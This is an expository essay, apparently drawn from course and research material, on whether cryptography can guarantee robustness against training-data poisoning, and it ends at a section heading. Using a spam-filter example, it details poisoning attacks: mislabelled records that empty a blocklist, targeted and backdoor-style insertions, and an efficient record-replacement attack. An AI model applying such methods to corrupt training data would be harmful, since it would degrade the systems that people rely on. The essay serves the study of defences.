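# Cryptographic guarantees against training-data poisoning

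## What would a cryptographic guarantee against data poisoning be?

Data poisoning means adding, changing, removing or selecting training records to change what the trained model does. Anyone who can write to the data can try it, such as a user who mislabels messages, a website owner who plants text for a crawler to collect, or an employee at a labelling firm. Theorists have studied the problem, which they call adversarial noise, since the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's work in 1985. The usual defences are statistical. They screen for records that seem out of place, or limit how much any single record can affect the model during training.

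Cryptography, the field behind encryption and digital signatures, offers a different sort of assurance. *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, 2026), the opening lecture of an MIT course, lays out the standard recipe for its results: define the task, describe the attacker, define what counts as secure, and then prove that a solution is secure if a stated assumption holds. The attacker may use any strategy that fits within a limit on computing time, including strategies nobody has thought of yet. This is attractive to anyone worried about poisoning, because a defence tuned to known attacks may fail against a new one. It is less clear which statement about a trained model one would want to prove. Several different statements are called "cryptographic guarantees", and telling them apart requires definitions from both learning theory and cryptography.

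### Learning with error ε and confidence δ

Suppose a company wants to train a spam filter on 10,000 messages, each labelled "spam" or "legitimate", with 100 messages from each of 100 contributors. To keep the arithmetic easy, assume the filter is a blocklist that flags any message containing at least one listed word. The company has narrowed the candidates to 280 words, so there are 2^280 possible lists. Assume one of them sorts all mail correctly. To look for it, the company starts with all 280 words on the list and removes every word that appears in a message labelled legitimate.

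The list that remains agrees with every label in the sample. Whether it will do well on new mail is a further question, and the standard way to put that question is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that Valiant proposed in 1984. In the definition that Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, use, the records are independent draws from one unknown distribution D, the labels follow an unknown rule c from a known class of rules, and the learner must return a model h with

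Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)] ≤ ε, for a fresh x drawn from D,

except with probability δ. So ε is the share of fresh inputs on which the model may err, and δ is the chance of a sample so unlucky that the model does worse than that.

For ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, 10,000 messages are enough. A list that errs on more than 2% of mail agrees with one random labelled message with probability below 0.98, and with all 10,000 with probability below 0.98^10,000. There are at most 2^280 such lists, so the chance that any of them fits the whole sample is below 2^280 × 0.98^10,000, which is about 0.0004.

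The calculation assumes independent draws and truthful labels. Yizhi Huang, who co-wrote the noise paper, concedes in an interview for Columbia University's *Voices of CS* that most real-life data do not satisfy the assumption of independent draws. Messages from one contributor, for example, surely resemble each other. A poisoner can do far more damage to the calculation with one record in 10,000, by submitting a message that contains all 280 words and labeling it legitimate. The rule then removes every word from the list, and the filter flags nothing.

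### How an attacker may corrupt the sample

Learning theorists describe attackers by the corruption rate η, which is the share of training records the attacker controls, and by how those records are selected. Under malicious noise, which Valiant introduced, the attacker gains control of each record independently with probability η. He replaces each record he controls with anything he likes, knowing the records so far but not the ones to come. With η = 1%, he replaces about 100 randomly selected messages out of the 10,000.

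Under nasty noise, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced in 2002, the attacker reads the entire clean sample and then chooses which records to replace. Only the number of records he replaces is random, and it follows the binomial distribution Bin(n, η).

Suppose that "invoice" is among the 280 candidate words and that 60 legitimate messages in the sample contain it. Only those 60 messages would take "invoice" off the blocklist. A nasty attacker with about 100 replacements can delete them all, so the word stays on the list and the filter blocks every invoice that the company's customers send. A malicious attacker could delete all 60 only if the coin selected every one, which happens with probability 10^−120. He can add poison, but the rest of the sample stays representative, and added records can only remove words from this learner's blocklist.

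In the Columbia interview, Huang illustrates malicious noise with a company that gathers data from several sources, some of them hostile, and nasty noise with a company whose only source withholds or alters records for its own ends. On that reading, one hostile contributor among the 100 roughly fits the malicious model with η = 1%, and an intruder with write access to the finished database fits the nasty model. Blanc and colleagues note that under both models the error is essentially at least η, whatever the learner does.

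Both models also measure damage by the average error on fresh inputs, and many attackers have no interest in the average. Targeted poisoning aims at an error on one chosen input. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, show the attacker the test message x in advance and give him a budget of b records, to spend (depending on the variant) on replacing records, flipping labels, adding or removing. Replacement is the main case, and they describe it as essentially the targeted version of nasty noise. For a clean training set S, the risk is

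E[ max over S′ of 1{h_S′(x) ≠ y} ],

where the average runs over test messages x with true label y, S′ ranges over all training sets within the attacker's budget of S, and h_S′ is the model that comes out of training on S′. The maximum sits inside the average, so the attacker may craft a separate attack for every test message. When the aim is average error the maximum sits outside, and one corrupted dataset has to do all the damage. Targeted risk is therefore never the smaller of the two, and it can be much larger.

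On the spam filter, a spammer who is planning a campaign submits a copy of his own advertisement and labels it legitimate. The rule strikes out the three or four blocklist words in it. His advertisement now gets through, while the filter's accuracy on everyone else's mail may hardly move. (A backdoor is a relative of this attack, in which the model misbehaves on any input that carries a trigger, and the attacker adds the trigger later.)

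Gao and colleagues add two useful refinements. First, they distinguish attackers who know the learner's random choices from attackers who do not. This distinction matters when someone proposes publishing those choices so that others can check the training run. Second, they define learners that attach a robustness certificate to each prediction. The certificate is a number k, and it guarantees that the prediction would have been the same if an attacker had corrupted up to k training records. This guarantee is a property of the learning algorithm and requires no cryptographic keys.

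### Security games

Cryptographers define security through a game between an attacker and a challenger, who plays the honest user and holds any secret keys. A scheme is secure if every polynomial-time attacker wins with at most negligible probability. An attacker is polynomial-time if its computing time grows no faster than some polynomial in the security parameter λ, which sets key lengths. A probability is negligible if, for every polynomial in λ, it is smaller than one over that polynomial once λ is large enough. For example, 2^−λ is negligible. It stays below 1/λ^10 from λ = 59 onward, and below 1/λ^1000 from some much larger λ onward. The function 1/λ^10 is not negligible. Changing λ does not affect δ, which depends on the number and quality of the training records.

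*Cryptographic Definitions*, a set of course notes by Wu, presents the usual game for digital signatures. The challenger generates a secret signing key and a public verification key, and gives the attacker the public key. The attacker may then request signatures on any messages he chooses. He wins if he produces a valid signature on a message he did not ask to have signed. The scheme is unforgeable if no efficient attacker can win with more than negligible probability.

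Strong unforgeability changes only the winning condition. In *Strongly Unforgeable Signatures Based on Computational Diffie-Hellman*, Boneh, Shen and Waters let the attacker also win by producing a new signature on a message that has already been signed. They point to an earlier scheme by Waters that is unforgeable in the ordinary sense, although anyone who sees one signature on a message can easily derive many others. If the company used such a scheme and removed duplicates by comparing whole files, signature included, an attacker could enter a single genuine record 500 times, each time with a different signature. This would be an effective way to poison any learner that counts word frequencies. Comparing only the messages would prevent it. Neither notion covers replay, as UMass Amherst's *Digital Signatures* points out, so a signed record from last year's dataset passes the check again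 this year unless the company adds counters or time stamps.

A commitment is a short value that fixes a dataset, so that nobody can change the dataset later without being noticed. In the Stanford lecture *Applied Zero Knowledge Proofs*, Boneh and Chen (2025) define it by an algorithm that takes a message m and some randomness r and returns a value com. The scheme is binding if no efficient attacker can find one com that opens to two different messages, except with negligible probability. It is hiding if com reveals nothing about m. The simplest construction sets com = H(m, r), where H is a collision-resistant hash function. H maps inputs of any practical length to, say, 32 bytes, so many pairs of inputs must share an output, but no efficient attacker can find such a pair.

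A Merkle tree lets a company reveal single records from a dataset without showing the rest. The company hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value remains. This value, the root, is the commitment. To prove that a record is at position i, the company supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the checker recomputes the path to the root. For 10,000 records, padded to 16,384 = 2^14, the proof is 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

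The proof that the tree is binding is a reduction, the standard form of proof in cryptography, which turns any successful attacker into a solver for a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. Stanford University's *Problem Set 2* (2026) sets this proof as an exercise. Suppose an attacker can produce a root, a position i and two different records, each with a list of neighbouring hashes that passes the check. The two checks start from different records and end at the same root, so at the first level where their results agree, the inputs to the hash function H must have been different. Those inputs are a collision in H, and finding them takes about thirty hash evaluations on top of the attacker's own work. An attacker who cheats the tree with probability p therefore yields a collision finder that succeeds with probability p, so if H is collision resistant, p is negligible. Goldwasser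 and Vaikuntanathan call this pattern "win-win": either the scheme is secure or somebody has broken the assumption.

A SNARK is a short proof, quick to check, that the prover did a stated computation correctly on data she knows. The checker sees a public statement, and the prover holds a witness that makes it true. In the lecture by Boneh and Chen, one such statement is "I know an m such that SHA256(m) = 0". In the case of the spam filter, the public part would be the Merkle root, the training rule and the finished blocklist, and the witness would be the 10,000 messages. Three properties matter:

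- Completeness: a prover who has a valid witness and follows the procedure convinces the checker.
- Knowledge soundness: if an efficient prover convinces the checker with more than negligible probability, then there is an efficient procedure, the extractor, that recovers a valid witness from that prover's program.
- Zero knowledge: a simulator without the witness can produce proofs that no efficient checker can tell from real ones, so a proof leaks nothing about the messages beyond the fact that the statement is true. (The term zk-SNARK marks the schemes with this property.)

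The extractor is needed because proving that a suitable dataset exists is not enough. The hash function compresses, so astronomically many datasets share any given 32-byte root, and almost certainly one of them trains to whatever blocklist a cheating prover wants to publish. The proof must therefore show that the prover actually had such a dataset. Binding then ensures that she could not have had two with the same root.

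Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. It adds an algorithm called Eval to the usual ones for generating keys, encrypting and decrypting. Eval turns an encryption of x into an encryption of f(x). If f is the training algorithm, a server can train a model on data it cannot read, and the holders of the secret key decrypt only the result.

The basic security game for encryption tests only secrecy. The attacker names two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and guesses which it is. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can guess correctly more than half the time, except by a negligible margin. This game doesn't stop an attacker from altering a ciphertext, which FHE is designed to allow. Wu's notes describe a stricter game, chosen-ciphertext security, in which the attacker may also have any ciphertext decrypted except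 the one he has to guess about. An FHE scheme always fails this test. The attacker uses Eval to flip the first bit of the message inside the challenge ciphertext and asks for the result to be decrypted. The result decrypts to a different message, so it cannot be the forbidden ciphertext, and the challenger must decrypt it. The attacker then flips the bit back to recover the original message. Somebody who handles the company's encrypted records could use the same method to change "spam" to "legitimate" without learning what the message was.

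### Authentic data, correct computation, robust model

When someone advertises a cryptographic guarantee for a training run, they may mean any of the following.

1. The data are authentic. Every record in the committed dataset carries a valid signature from a registered contributor.
2. The computation was correct. The published model is the output of the stated algorithm on the committed dataset.
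3. The model is robust. For every polynomial-time attacker who corrupts the sample at rate η, the model errs on at most a share ε of fresh inputs, except with probability δ plus something negligible in λ.

Signatures and commitments address authenticity, and SNARKs address correct computation. Robustness depends on the distribution D and the true labelling rule c, neither of which appears in the security games for signatures, commitments, SNARKs or FHE, where a record is just a string of bits. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan note on a slide about verifying models that h being the output of Train(Data, Randomness) does not necessarily imply that h is accurate, robust, aligned or fair, or that it uses data as prescribed.

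Suppose the spam filter company uses all of these tools. Each contributor has a signing key, and the company checks all 10,000 signatures, publishes the Merkle root, runs the strike-out rule and attaches a zk-SNARK to the resulting blocklist. A spammer has paid one contributor. Of her 100 messages, 99 are ordinary mail with honest labels, and the last contains all 280 candidate words and is labelled "legitimate". She signs it with her own key. All the signatures are valid, the root matches and the proof verifies, because the company ran its rule on the data it committed to. But the rule strikes out every candidate word, so the blocklist is empty. If 40% of incoming mail is spam, the filter's error is 40%, instead of the 2% calculated for clean data.

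The attack took almost no computing power and did not involve forging a signature or finding a collision, so neither limiting the attacker's running time nor doubling every key length would have stopped it. The company could detect this crude version by testing the filter on some mail it trusts. It would have much more trouble detecting a spammer who slips a copy of his own advertisement into the training data, because that barely changes the filter's overall accuracy.

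Boneh and Chen describe a similar case, in which a camera signs each photograph and a newspaper's editing software attaches a zk-SNARK proving that the stated edits turn the signed original into the printed picture. Someone who photographs a staged scene with the camera still gets a valid proof.

Robustness also does not require the other two guarantees. A learner that tolerates 1% of corrupted records does so whether or not anyone signed them. Suppose the company changes its rule and removes a word from the blocklist only when it appears in legitimate-labelled messages from at least three different contributors. Two hostile contributors then cannot get a true spam word removed, however much computing power they have. The drawback is that a harmless word used by only one or two people stays on the blocklist, so the filter blocks some legitimate mail. Signatures help here because without them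 one attacker could pose as three contributors. But the guarantee holds only if at most two of the 100 contributors are hostile, which signatures cannot establish.

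## Does it help that a poisoner has limited computing power?

Limiting a poisoner's computing power would not have stopped the bribed contributor, but she was attacking a crude learner. Against a better learner, the only attacks that work might take too long to compute, much as an eavesdropper facing a good cipher can do no better than try every key. One way to test this is to work out how much computation an attacker needs to cause the damage that no learner can prevent.

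### Damage that no learner can prevent

Suppose two blocklists differ only in the word "casino", and a share p of all mail contains that word and no other candidate word. Whenever a malicious attacker gains control of a record, he submits a casino message with the wrong label. Honest casino messages then make up (1 − η)p of the sample, and false ones make up η. If p = η/(1 − η), these shares are equal, so the company sees half the casino messages labelled "spam" and half labelled "legitimate", whichever list is correct. Whichever list it publishes, the other may be right, in which case the filter errs on a share η/(1 − η) of all mail, or 1.01% for η = 1%.

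A nasty attacker can do about twice as much harm. If casino messages make up 2η of the mail, he relabels half of them, and the company again sees an even split. This raises the floor to 2η, or 2%. Blanc and colleagues credit the first floor to Kearns and Li (1993) and the second to Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, and note that both hold for any class of rules that meets mild conditions. Both floors apply to learners with deterministic decision rules. A learner that makes random choices can do somewhat better, but by at most a constant factor.

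An attacker can enforce these lower bounds on error by typing one word and picking a label. This takes almost no computation, so no assumption about computationally hard problems can lower the bounds. The best achievable error is also not much higher than the bounds, because a learner with unlimited time can search the whole class for the rule that best fits the sample, which keeps its error to at most a constant times η.

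Targeted poisoning does more damage, and the amount depends on how rich the class of rules is. Richness is usually measured by the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For the blocklists d is 280, because they can give the 280 messages made of a single candidate word any combination of labels, and there are only 2^280 lists, too few to do the same for a larger set of inputs. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proves that in the realizable case, where some rule in the class is always right, the best achievable error is Θ(dη), meaning dη up to constant factors.

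An example shows where the d comes from. Suppose each of the 280 words appears alone in 0.1% of messages, and the other 72% of the mail contains none of them. A sample of 10,000 then holds about ten messages for each word. An attacker who may replace ten records (η = 0.1%) learns that the target message contains the word "casino", one of the 280, and replaces the casino messages in the sample with harmless ones. More than half the time, ten replacements remove them all, and the company has to guess whether the target is spam. If each word is as likely to indicate spam as not, the filter misclassifies about 8% of targets. An attacker without a target would have to use the ten records on a word or two, which would lower the filter's accuracy by a few tenths of a percent.

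A majority vote among many models limits the error to the same order. If an attacker can replace b = ηn of the n records in a sample, a defender can split the sample into 5b groups, train a model on each, and let the models vote. The attacker can corrupt at most b of the models, a fifth of them, so he can change the outcome only on inputs where at least three tenths of the honest models were already wrong. A good learner with n records errs on roughly d/n of inputs. Each group has 1/(5η) records, so each honest model errs on about 5dη of inputs, and at least three tenths of them err together on at most 5dη/0.3, or about 17dη, of inputs. The winning margin also certifies robustness, because it determines how many models an attacker would have to corrupt to change the outcome. Hanneke and colleagues' learner certifies its predictions against about ηn replacements on all but a share ε of inputs.

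If no rule in the class is perfect, the learner can only hope to come close to the best one. This is the agnostic case, and the quantity of interest is the excess error over the best rule. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, proved that the optimal excess is about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. For the blocklists and 10,000 messages, leaving out the constants, the two rates are:

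| Corrupted messages | η | Realizable, dη | Agnostic, √(dη) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 36 | 0.36% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.8 | 1.7 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so both bounds become vacuous at η = 1/d, which is about 36 messages. One hostile contributor with 100 messages far exceeds that. For a class with d = 1,000,000, the threshold is one record in a million. These rates are for the worst distribution of mail. The error on a real mailbox may be lower, but a guarantee for every distribution has to cover the worst one.

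The square root comes from a problem about a coin. A learner sees n tosses and predicts one more, and an attacker who knows the answer may alter a share η of the tosses. Let F(p) be the chance that the learner predicts heads when the coin has bias p. A learner that does well on clean data must have F near 0 at p = 1/2 − √η and near 1 at p = 1/2 + √η. F therefore rises by nearly 1 over an interval of length 2√η, so some step of length about η raises it by about √η. The attacker picks a coin with that bias and shifts its apparent bias by η, away from the true answer. With d coins, he can make all his changes to the tosses of the one the learner must predict, which turns η into dη.

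A deterministic learner does far worse here, because F jumps abruptly for any particular sample. Hanneke and colleagues showed that an attacker can force a deterministic learner to at least twice the error of the best rule, which for a nearly fair coin means being wrong almost every time. Chornomaz and colleagues avoid this jump by picking a rule at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with the number of mistakes the rule makes on the sample. They also show that some learner achieves the same guarantee even when the attacker can see its random bits, which removes one objection to publishing those bits.

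### Codes that beat a bounded adversary

In error correction, limiting the adversary's computing power helps, and this is the best reason to hope that it might help in learning. A sender encodes a message with some redundancy, a hostile channel alters some of the symbols, and a receiver tries to recover the message. If the channel has unlimited computing power, a binary code that carries information at a reasonable rate cannot guarantee recovery once a quarter of the bits are wrong. Some pair of codewords differs in only about half the positions, and the channel can alter half of those, leaving a word equally close to both.

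Micali, Peikert, Sudan and Wilson, in *Optimal Error Correction Against Computationally Bounded Noise* (2005), showed that a sender with a signing key can tolerate many more errors if the channel runs in polynomial time. Their construction uses list decoding, which recovers a short list of candidate messages when there are too many errors to recover a single one.

1. The sender holds a secret signing key, and everyone else, including the channel, knows the verification key. The sender also keeps a counter.
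2. To send a message, the sender raises the counter, signs the message together with the counter, and encodes message, counter and signature with a list-decodable code.
3. The channel alters up to the permitted share of symbols.
4. The receiver runs the list decoder and gets a short list of candidates. The original is on it, because the number of errors is within the decoder's range.
5. The receiver discards every candidate whose signature fails, and takes the one with the highest counter from those that remain.

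To fool the receiver, the channel would need a second candidate on the list with a valid signature and a counter at least as high as the real message's. The sender never signed such a message, so the channel would have to forge a signature. Old messages have genuine signatures but lower counters, so resending them fails. With this method, binary codes tolerate any error rate below one half. For large alphabets, a code in which a share R of the symbols carries information tolerates errors in a share 1 − √R of its symbols, compared with (1 − R)/2 for ordinary unique decoding. At R = 1/4, that is 50% instead of 37.5%.

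A learner facing poisoned data is in a similar position to the receiver of a coded message. In the casino example, the company had narrowed the answer to two blocklists and needed a way to choose between them. But the sender in the coding problem knows the message and signs it. Nobody signs the correct blocklist, and if somebody could, the company would not need to learn it. Contributors can sign individual records, but each list fits half of the casino records, and a valid signature doesn't show which half came from honest contributors.

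### Changing about √m of m records

The floors come from distributions that a theorist designed to be hard. For ordinary data and a decent learner, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, give a mostly negative answer to whether a successful attack could exist but be too hard to find.

Their attacker picks a bad event that he can check efficiently, such as "the filter misjudges this particular message" or "the filter errs on more than 2% of mail". On m clean records, the event happens with probability μ. The learner is deterministic, and for an attacker who knows the random seed a training run with a fixed seed is deterministic too. The attacker reads the records as they arrive and may replace any of them, but only with correctly labelled ones. He can run the learner on data of his own and draw fresh samples from the distribution.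 The theorem states that a polynomial-time attacker can raise the probability of the event from μ to any ρ below 1, and that the average number of records he replaces is at most

(2/μ) · √(m · ln(2/(1 − ρ))).

For m = 1,000,000, μ = 1/2 and ρ = 0.99, this comes to about 9,200 records, or 0.9% of the data. An event that had a 50% chance of happening becomes almost certain, and an auditor who checks every label finds nothing wrong.

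A running score helps explain how the attack works. After each record, the score is the probability that the bad event will happen if all the remaining records are honest random draws. It starts at μ and ends at 1 if the event has happened or 0 if it hasn't. Honest records move the score up and down, but don't change it on average.

The attacker fixes a small threshold τ. Before accepting the next record, he checks whether some correctly labelled record would raise the score by at least τ, and if so he inserts it. If not, he looks at the record that has arrived and swaps it only if it would lower the score by more than τ, using a replacement that does not lower the score.

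The records he leaves alone therefore move the score only in small steps, with no downward drift. A million such steps partly cancel, and their sum is typically around τ√m. Azuma's inequality, a standard bound on such sums, makes much larger totals very unlikely. If τ is well below μ/√m, the untouched records almost never lower the score from μ to 0, and since it must end at 0 or 1, it nearly always ends at 1. Each intervention raises the score by about τ, and the score can rise by no more than 1 − μ in total, so there are at most about (1 − μ)/τ interventions. In the example, τ is about 0.00011, so this limit is about 4,400. The theorem's figure of 9,200 is higher because a real attacker has to estimate the score by simulation, and because the formula is rounded up generously.

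This follows from a fact about probability called concentration of measure. If a fair coin is tossed a million times, about half of all possible sequences have at most 500,000 heads. The number of heads has a standard deviation of only 500, so turning about 1,200 heads into tails is enough to bring 99% of all sequences into that set. Similarly, for any set of outcomes with constant probability, almost every sequence of m independent draws is within a constant times √m changes of the set. The datasets that produce the bad event form such a set, so almost every clean dataset is close to a bad one. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody had already used this to show that the attacks exist.

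The new result is that an attacker can find the nearby dataset in polynomial time, using the running score to choose changes that push in the right direction. Random search would not work because most of the changes would cancel. For example, flipping 1,000 tosses at random changes the number of heads by only about 30.

This is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a security proof against all polynomial-time attackers than for anyone running a real system. The proof gives a running time of order m^12, which is 10^72 steps for a million records, and the attacker has to retrain the model repeatedly to estimate the score. By comparison, guessing a 128-bit key takes about 10^38 attempts. Nobody will carry out this attack as written, although an attacker who understands the particular learner may find a much faster one.

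The attacker also needs to be able to replace any record he chooses, which an intruder with write access to the whole pipeline can do but a hostile contributor cannot. In earlier attacks by the same researchers, the attacker controlled each record independently with probability p, as in the malicious noise model, and raised the probability of the bad event only by an amount proportional to p. Raising that probability to 50% required changing a constant fraction of the data.

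### If the bad event is negligibly likely on clean data

The factor 2/μ makes the theorem useless for rare events. At μ = 0.001 and m = 1,000,000, it allows the attacker 4.6 million replacements, more than there are records. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, removed most of the replacements this factor adds by changing how the attacker judges a record. He now looks at the factor by which the record multiplies the score, and intervenes when it is at least e^λ or at most e^−λ (here λ is the attack's threshold and is unrelated to key lengths). If the score falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, an attacker who looks at differences hardly notices, but one who looks at ratios sees that he has lost nine tenths of his chances.

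With T for the number of replacements, their analysis of an idealised attacker who knows the score exactly gives

λ · E[T] − mλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/μ).

The right-hand side is the distance the logarithm of the score must climb to reach certainty. Each replacement contributes at least λ, and each untouched record loses at most λ²/2 on average. Choosing the best λ gives E[T] ≤ √(2m · ln(1/μ)). For a million records:

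| Chance of the bad event on clean data | Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, to reach 99% | Etesami and colleagues, idealised |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 9,200 | 1,200 |
| 1/10 | 46,000 | 2,100 |
| 1/100 | 460,000 | 3,000 |
| 1/1,000 | more than all records | 3,700 |
| 2^−128 | more than all records | 13,300 |

In the last row, the bad event is as unlikely as guessing a 128-bit key, yet replacing only about 13,300 records (1.3%) in a typical clean dataset can produce it. An attacker with unlimited computing power could find those replacements.

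An attacker with limited computing power may not be able to, because the real attack has to estimate the score by simulation, and an event with probability 2^−128 would show up about once in 2^128 training runs. Etesami and colleagues prove a running time polynomial in m/(μδ), where δ is the attack's chance of failure. This stays polynomial as long as μ is at least one over some polynomial. It does not when μ is negligible, so limited computing power might protect a learner in that range.

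This is less encouraging than it looks, for two reasons. First, the long running time is that of one general-purpose attack that treats the learner as a black box, and other attacks can be much faster. One example is the spammer who mislabels a copy of his own advertisement. When trained on clean data, the strike-out rule has zero probability of letting that advertisement through, but his single false record makes it certain to get through.

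Second, most errors are not negligibly rare. A learner with m records typically errs on about d/m of inputs in the worst case. For the blocklists and a million records, that is 0.00028, which is small but still one over a polynomial. If a clean training run misjudges some message with that probability, about 4,000 replacements are enough in the idealised attack to make the mistake certain.

Poisoning is less of a threat to overall accuracy. The calculation that gave a failure probability of 0.0004 for 10,000 messages gives less than e^−20,000 for a million. For an idealised attacker who wants the filter to err on more than 2% of mail, the bound rises to about 200,000 replacements, a fifth of the sample. This helps explain why the attacks are compatible with the existence of learners, developed in robust statistics, that tolerate a share of corrupted data. Those learners limit the size of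 the error, whereas the attacks make an occasional error almost certain.

### Signatures that protect test inputs

Hardness can help against an attacker who leaves the training data alone and instead makes small changes to the input the trained model classifies. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had a negative result for this setting too. If the n features of an input are independent, a polynomial-time attacker can turn a constant error rate into near-certain error by changing about √n of them. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, avoid this result by using inputs whose parts are not independent, because one part is a signature on another.

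The construction starts from any classification task with a classifier that errs on a small share α of ordinary inputs but on a much larger share β when an attacker may change them slightly. In the related task built from it, the data-generating process creates a fresh pair of keys for every input x, signs x with the secret key, and then discards the secret key. The new input consists of x, the signature, and the verification key written in an error-correcting code. The new classifier decodes the verification key and checks the signature. If the check fails, it outputs a special symbol for "tampered". Otherwise, it classifies x as before.

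An attacker who can make only a few changes then has three options. He can alter the signature, but this doesn't change x or its correct label, so he gains nothing. He can alter x, but then he has to forge a valid signature on the new x. Or he can replace the verification key with one of his own and sign whatever he likes. The error-correcting code is meant to prevent this last attack, since turning one encoded key into another takes more changes than he is allowed.

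A polynomial-time attacker therefore achieves an error of about α, while an attacker with unlimited power still achieves about β. The signatures are short, so the unlimited attacker can find a valid one by exhaustive search and insert it without using up his budget. A second construction omits the "tampered" symbol, for systems that must always give an answer, such as a car reading a traffic sign. Its error is close to zero against polynomial-time attackers and about one half against unlimited ones. Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. If the two kinds of attacker have different success rates against some classifier, and inputs are easy to sample, then hard problems of the sort cryptography relies on must exist.

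Like the codes of Micali and his co-authors, the construction depends on an honest party signing the object before the attacker can alter it. Photographs of traffic signs are not signed, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that one might call the task ad hoc. They reply that before their work, no one had proved that computational hardness could help robust learning at all.

The protection also does not carry over to training data. It works because the attacker may change only a few symbols of each input, whereas a poisoner replaces whole records and can include a valid key and signature in each one. Even if every record had to be signed with one trusted key, the √m attack would still work if the attacker had enough genuinely signed records to choose from, because it does not require false labels.

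### When the learner runs out of time

Learners have limited computing power too, and an attacker can exploit that. In an example from Blanc and colleagues, the attacker only changes ones to zeros, but the learner would have to break a cryptographic primitive to recover. They use the example to separate nasty noise from malicious noise, assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and their existence is the weakest assumption on which most cryptography rests.

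The example uses a pseudorandom function, which anyone with its secret key can compute but whose outputs no efficient algorithm can tell from random bits without the key. Blanc and colleagues divide the possible inputs into a key side and a value side. Labels on the value side are outputs of the pseudorandom function, so they are useless without the key. Labels on the key side form a codeword from which the learner can work out the key, and each bit of the codeword is repeated across many inputs. A learner with clean data can find the key and then label every input.

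The codewords consist almost entirely of zeros. A nasty attacker finds the few records labeled one and relabels them as zeros. If the key side makes up 10% of the inputs, and 1% of a codeword's bits are ones, this changes only 0.1% of the records. The learner then sees only zeros on the key side, whatever the codeword was, and the labels on the value side look random, so no polynomial-time learner reaches even 51% accuracy.

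A malicious attacker cannot make the ones disappear, because he cannot choose which records to overwrite, but he can add records that contradict them. The learner then receives both labels for the same input, which shows that the bit was tampered with but not what it was. Blanc and colleagues choose a code that can be list-decoded even when a large share of the bits is missing in this way. The learner gets a short list of possible codewords, derives the candidate keys from each, and keeps the key that best predicts the value side.

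A pseudorandom function needs a random-looking key, but codewords made mostly of zeros are far from random. The key is therefore produced from the codeword and a short seed by an extractor, a procedure that distills nearly uniform bits from an uneven source. The seed is short enough for the learner to try every value.

Blanc and colleagues can make the gap arbitrarily large by choosing the code well. For any constant r, an efficient learner can learn some class of rules to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate η, but no efficient learner can learn that class under nasty noise at rate η/r. The gap disappears with unlimited time, because a learner could try every key of the pseudorandom function against the value side, and the error would again be proportional to the noise rate. Computational hardness therefore helps the attacker here, because it stops the learner from undoing a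 very simple corruption.

The separation requires a learner that relies on knowing the input distribution, which is uniform in the example. Blanc and colleagues prove that if a learner has to work for every distribution, tolerance of malicious noise carries over to nasty noise at the same rate, with error at most about 1.01 · (ε(1 − η) + η). Removing records has much the same effect as drawing them from a different distribution, which such a learner can already handle.

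They also find that the gap is at most a factor of about two in the noise rate for algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, meaning algorithms whose output does not change when the same input is added once with each label. Many natural algorithms work this way, but the learner in the example treats a contradiction as evidence of tampering. Blanc and colleagues call their class of rules artificial, and leave open whether learners that use contradictions in this way have an advantage on any natural class.

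## What do signatures on training data guarantee?

The √m attack requires an attacker who can replace any record. Signatures stop anyone without a key from altering or inventing records, but they don't stop an attacker from choosing among genuine ones, and in some cases the attack requires only that choice.

### A signed pipeline

Suppose each of the spam filter company's 100 contributors registers a verification key. For every message she submits, a contributor signs four things together: the name of this year's collection, an index from 1 to 100, the message, and its label. If she signed messages and labels separately, anyone who saw the signatures could attach her "legitimate" to a message she had called spam. The collector then does the following:

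1. He checks each signature against the contributor's registered key and rejects records that name a different collection.
2. He rejects a record if he already has one with the same contributor and index, or if the message is already in the set.
3. He puts the accepted records in order, builds a Merkle tree over them and publishes the root.

*OVIG* (2026), a protocol for verifying training runs, hashes each record's position into its leaf, so the root fixes the order as well as the contents. Many learning algorithms produce a different model when given the same records in a different order, so a checker needs both.

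For this pipeline, one can prove that every record the collector accepted was signed by the holder of a registered key, except with negligible probability. This holds against any polynomial-time attacker, even one who can read and alter all the traffic and holds some contributors' keys. If a contributor's key is still secret, every accepted record in her name has the message, label and index that she signed for this collection.

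The proof is another reduction, which uses the poisoner to break the signature scheme. A forger receives a verification key from a challenger, without the signing key. He assigns it to one of the 100 contributors at random, generates the other 99 key pairs himself, and runs the poisoner against the pipeline. Whenever the chosen contributor has to sign something, he asks the challenger for the signature. If the poisoner gets a false record accepted in some honest contributor's name with probability p, then with probability at least p/100 the name is the chosen contributor's and the record carries a forged signature. So p is at most 100 times the best forger's chance of success. If that chance is 2^−128, p is below 2^−121.

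The Merkle root also prevents anyone from later swapping a record without finding a hash collision. Someone who sees only the root must trust that the collector did his checks, but anyone who receives the dataset and its signatures can repeat those checks.

The theorem leaves a good deal open:

- A contributor can sign a false label, on purpose or by mistake. The bribed contributor did this.
- A thief with a contributor's key can sign anything in her name until the company revokes the key.
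- The collector can leave records out. A Merkle proof shows that a record is in the tree, but the root gives no sign of what is missing. Indices help a little, because a gap in a contributor's numbering shows that something is absent. To prove that the collector dropped it, she would need a signed receipt from him.
- Someone can replay old records if the collector neglects to check the name of the collection.
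- Anyone who has more valid records than the dataset needs can select the ones that suit him.

### Poisoning by selection

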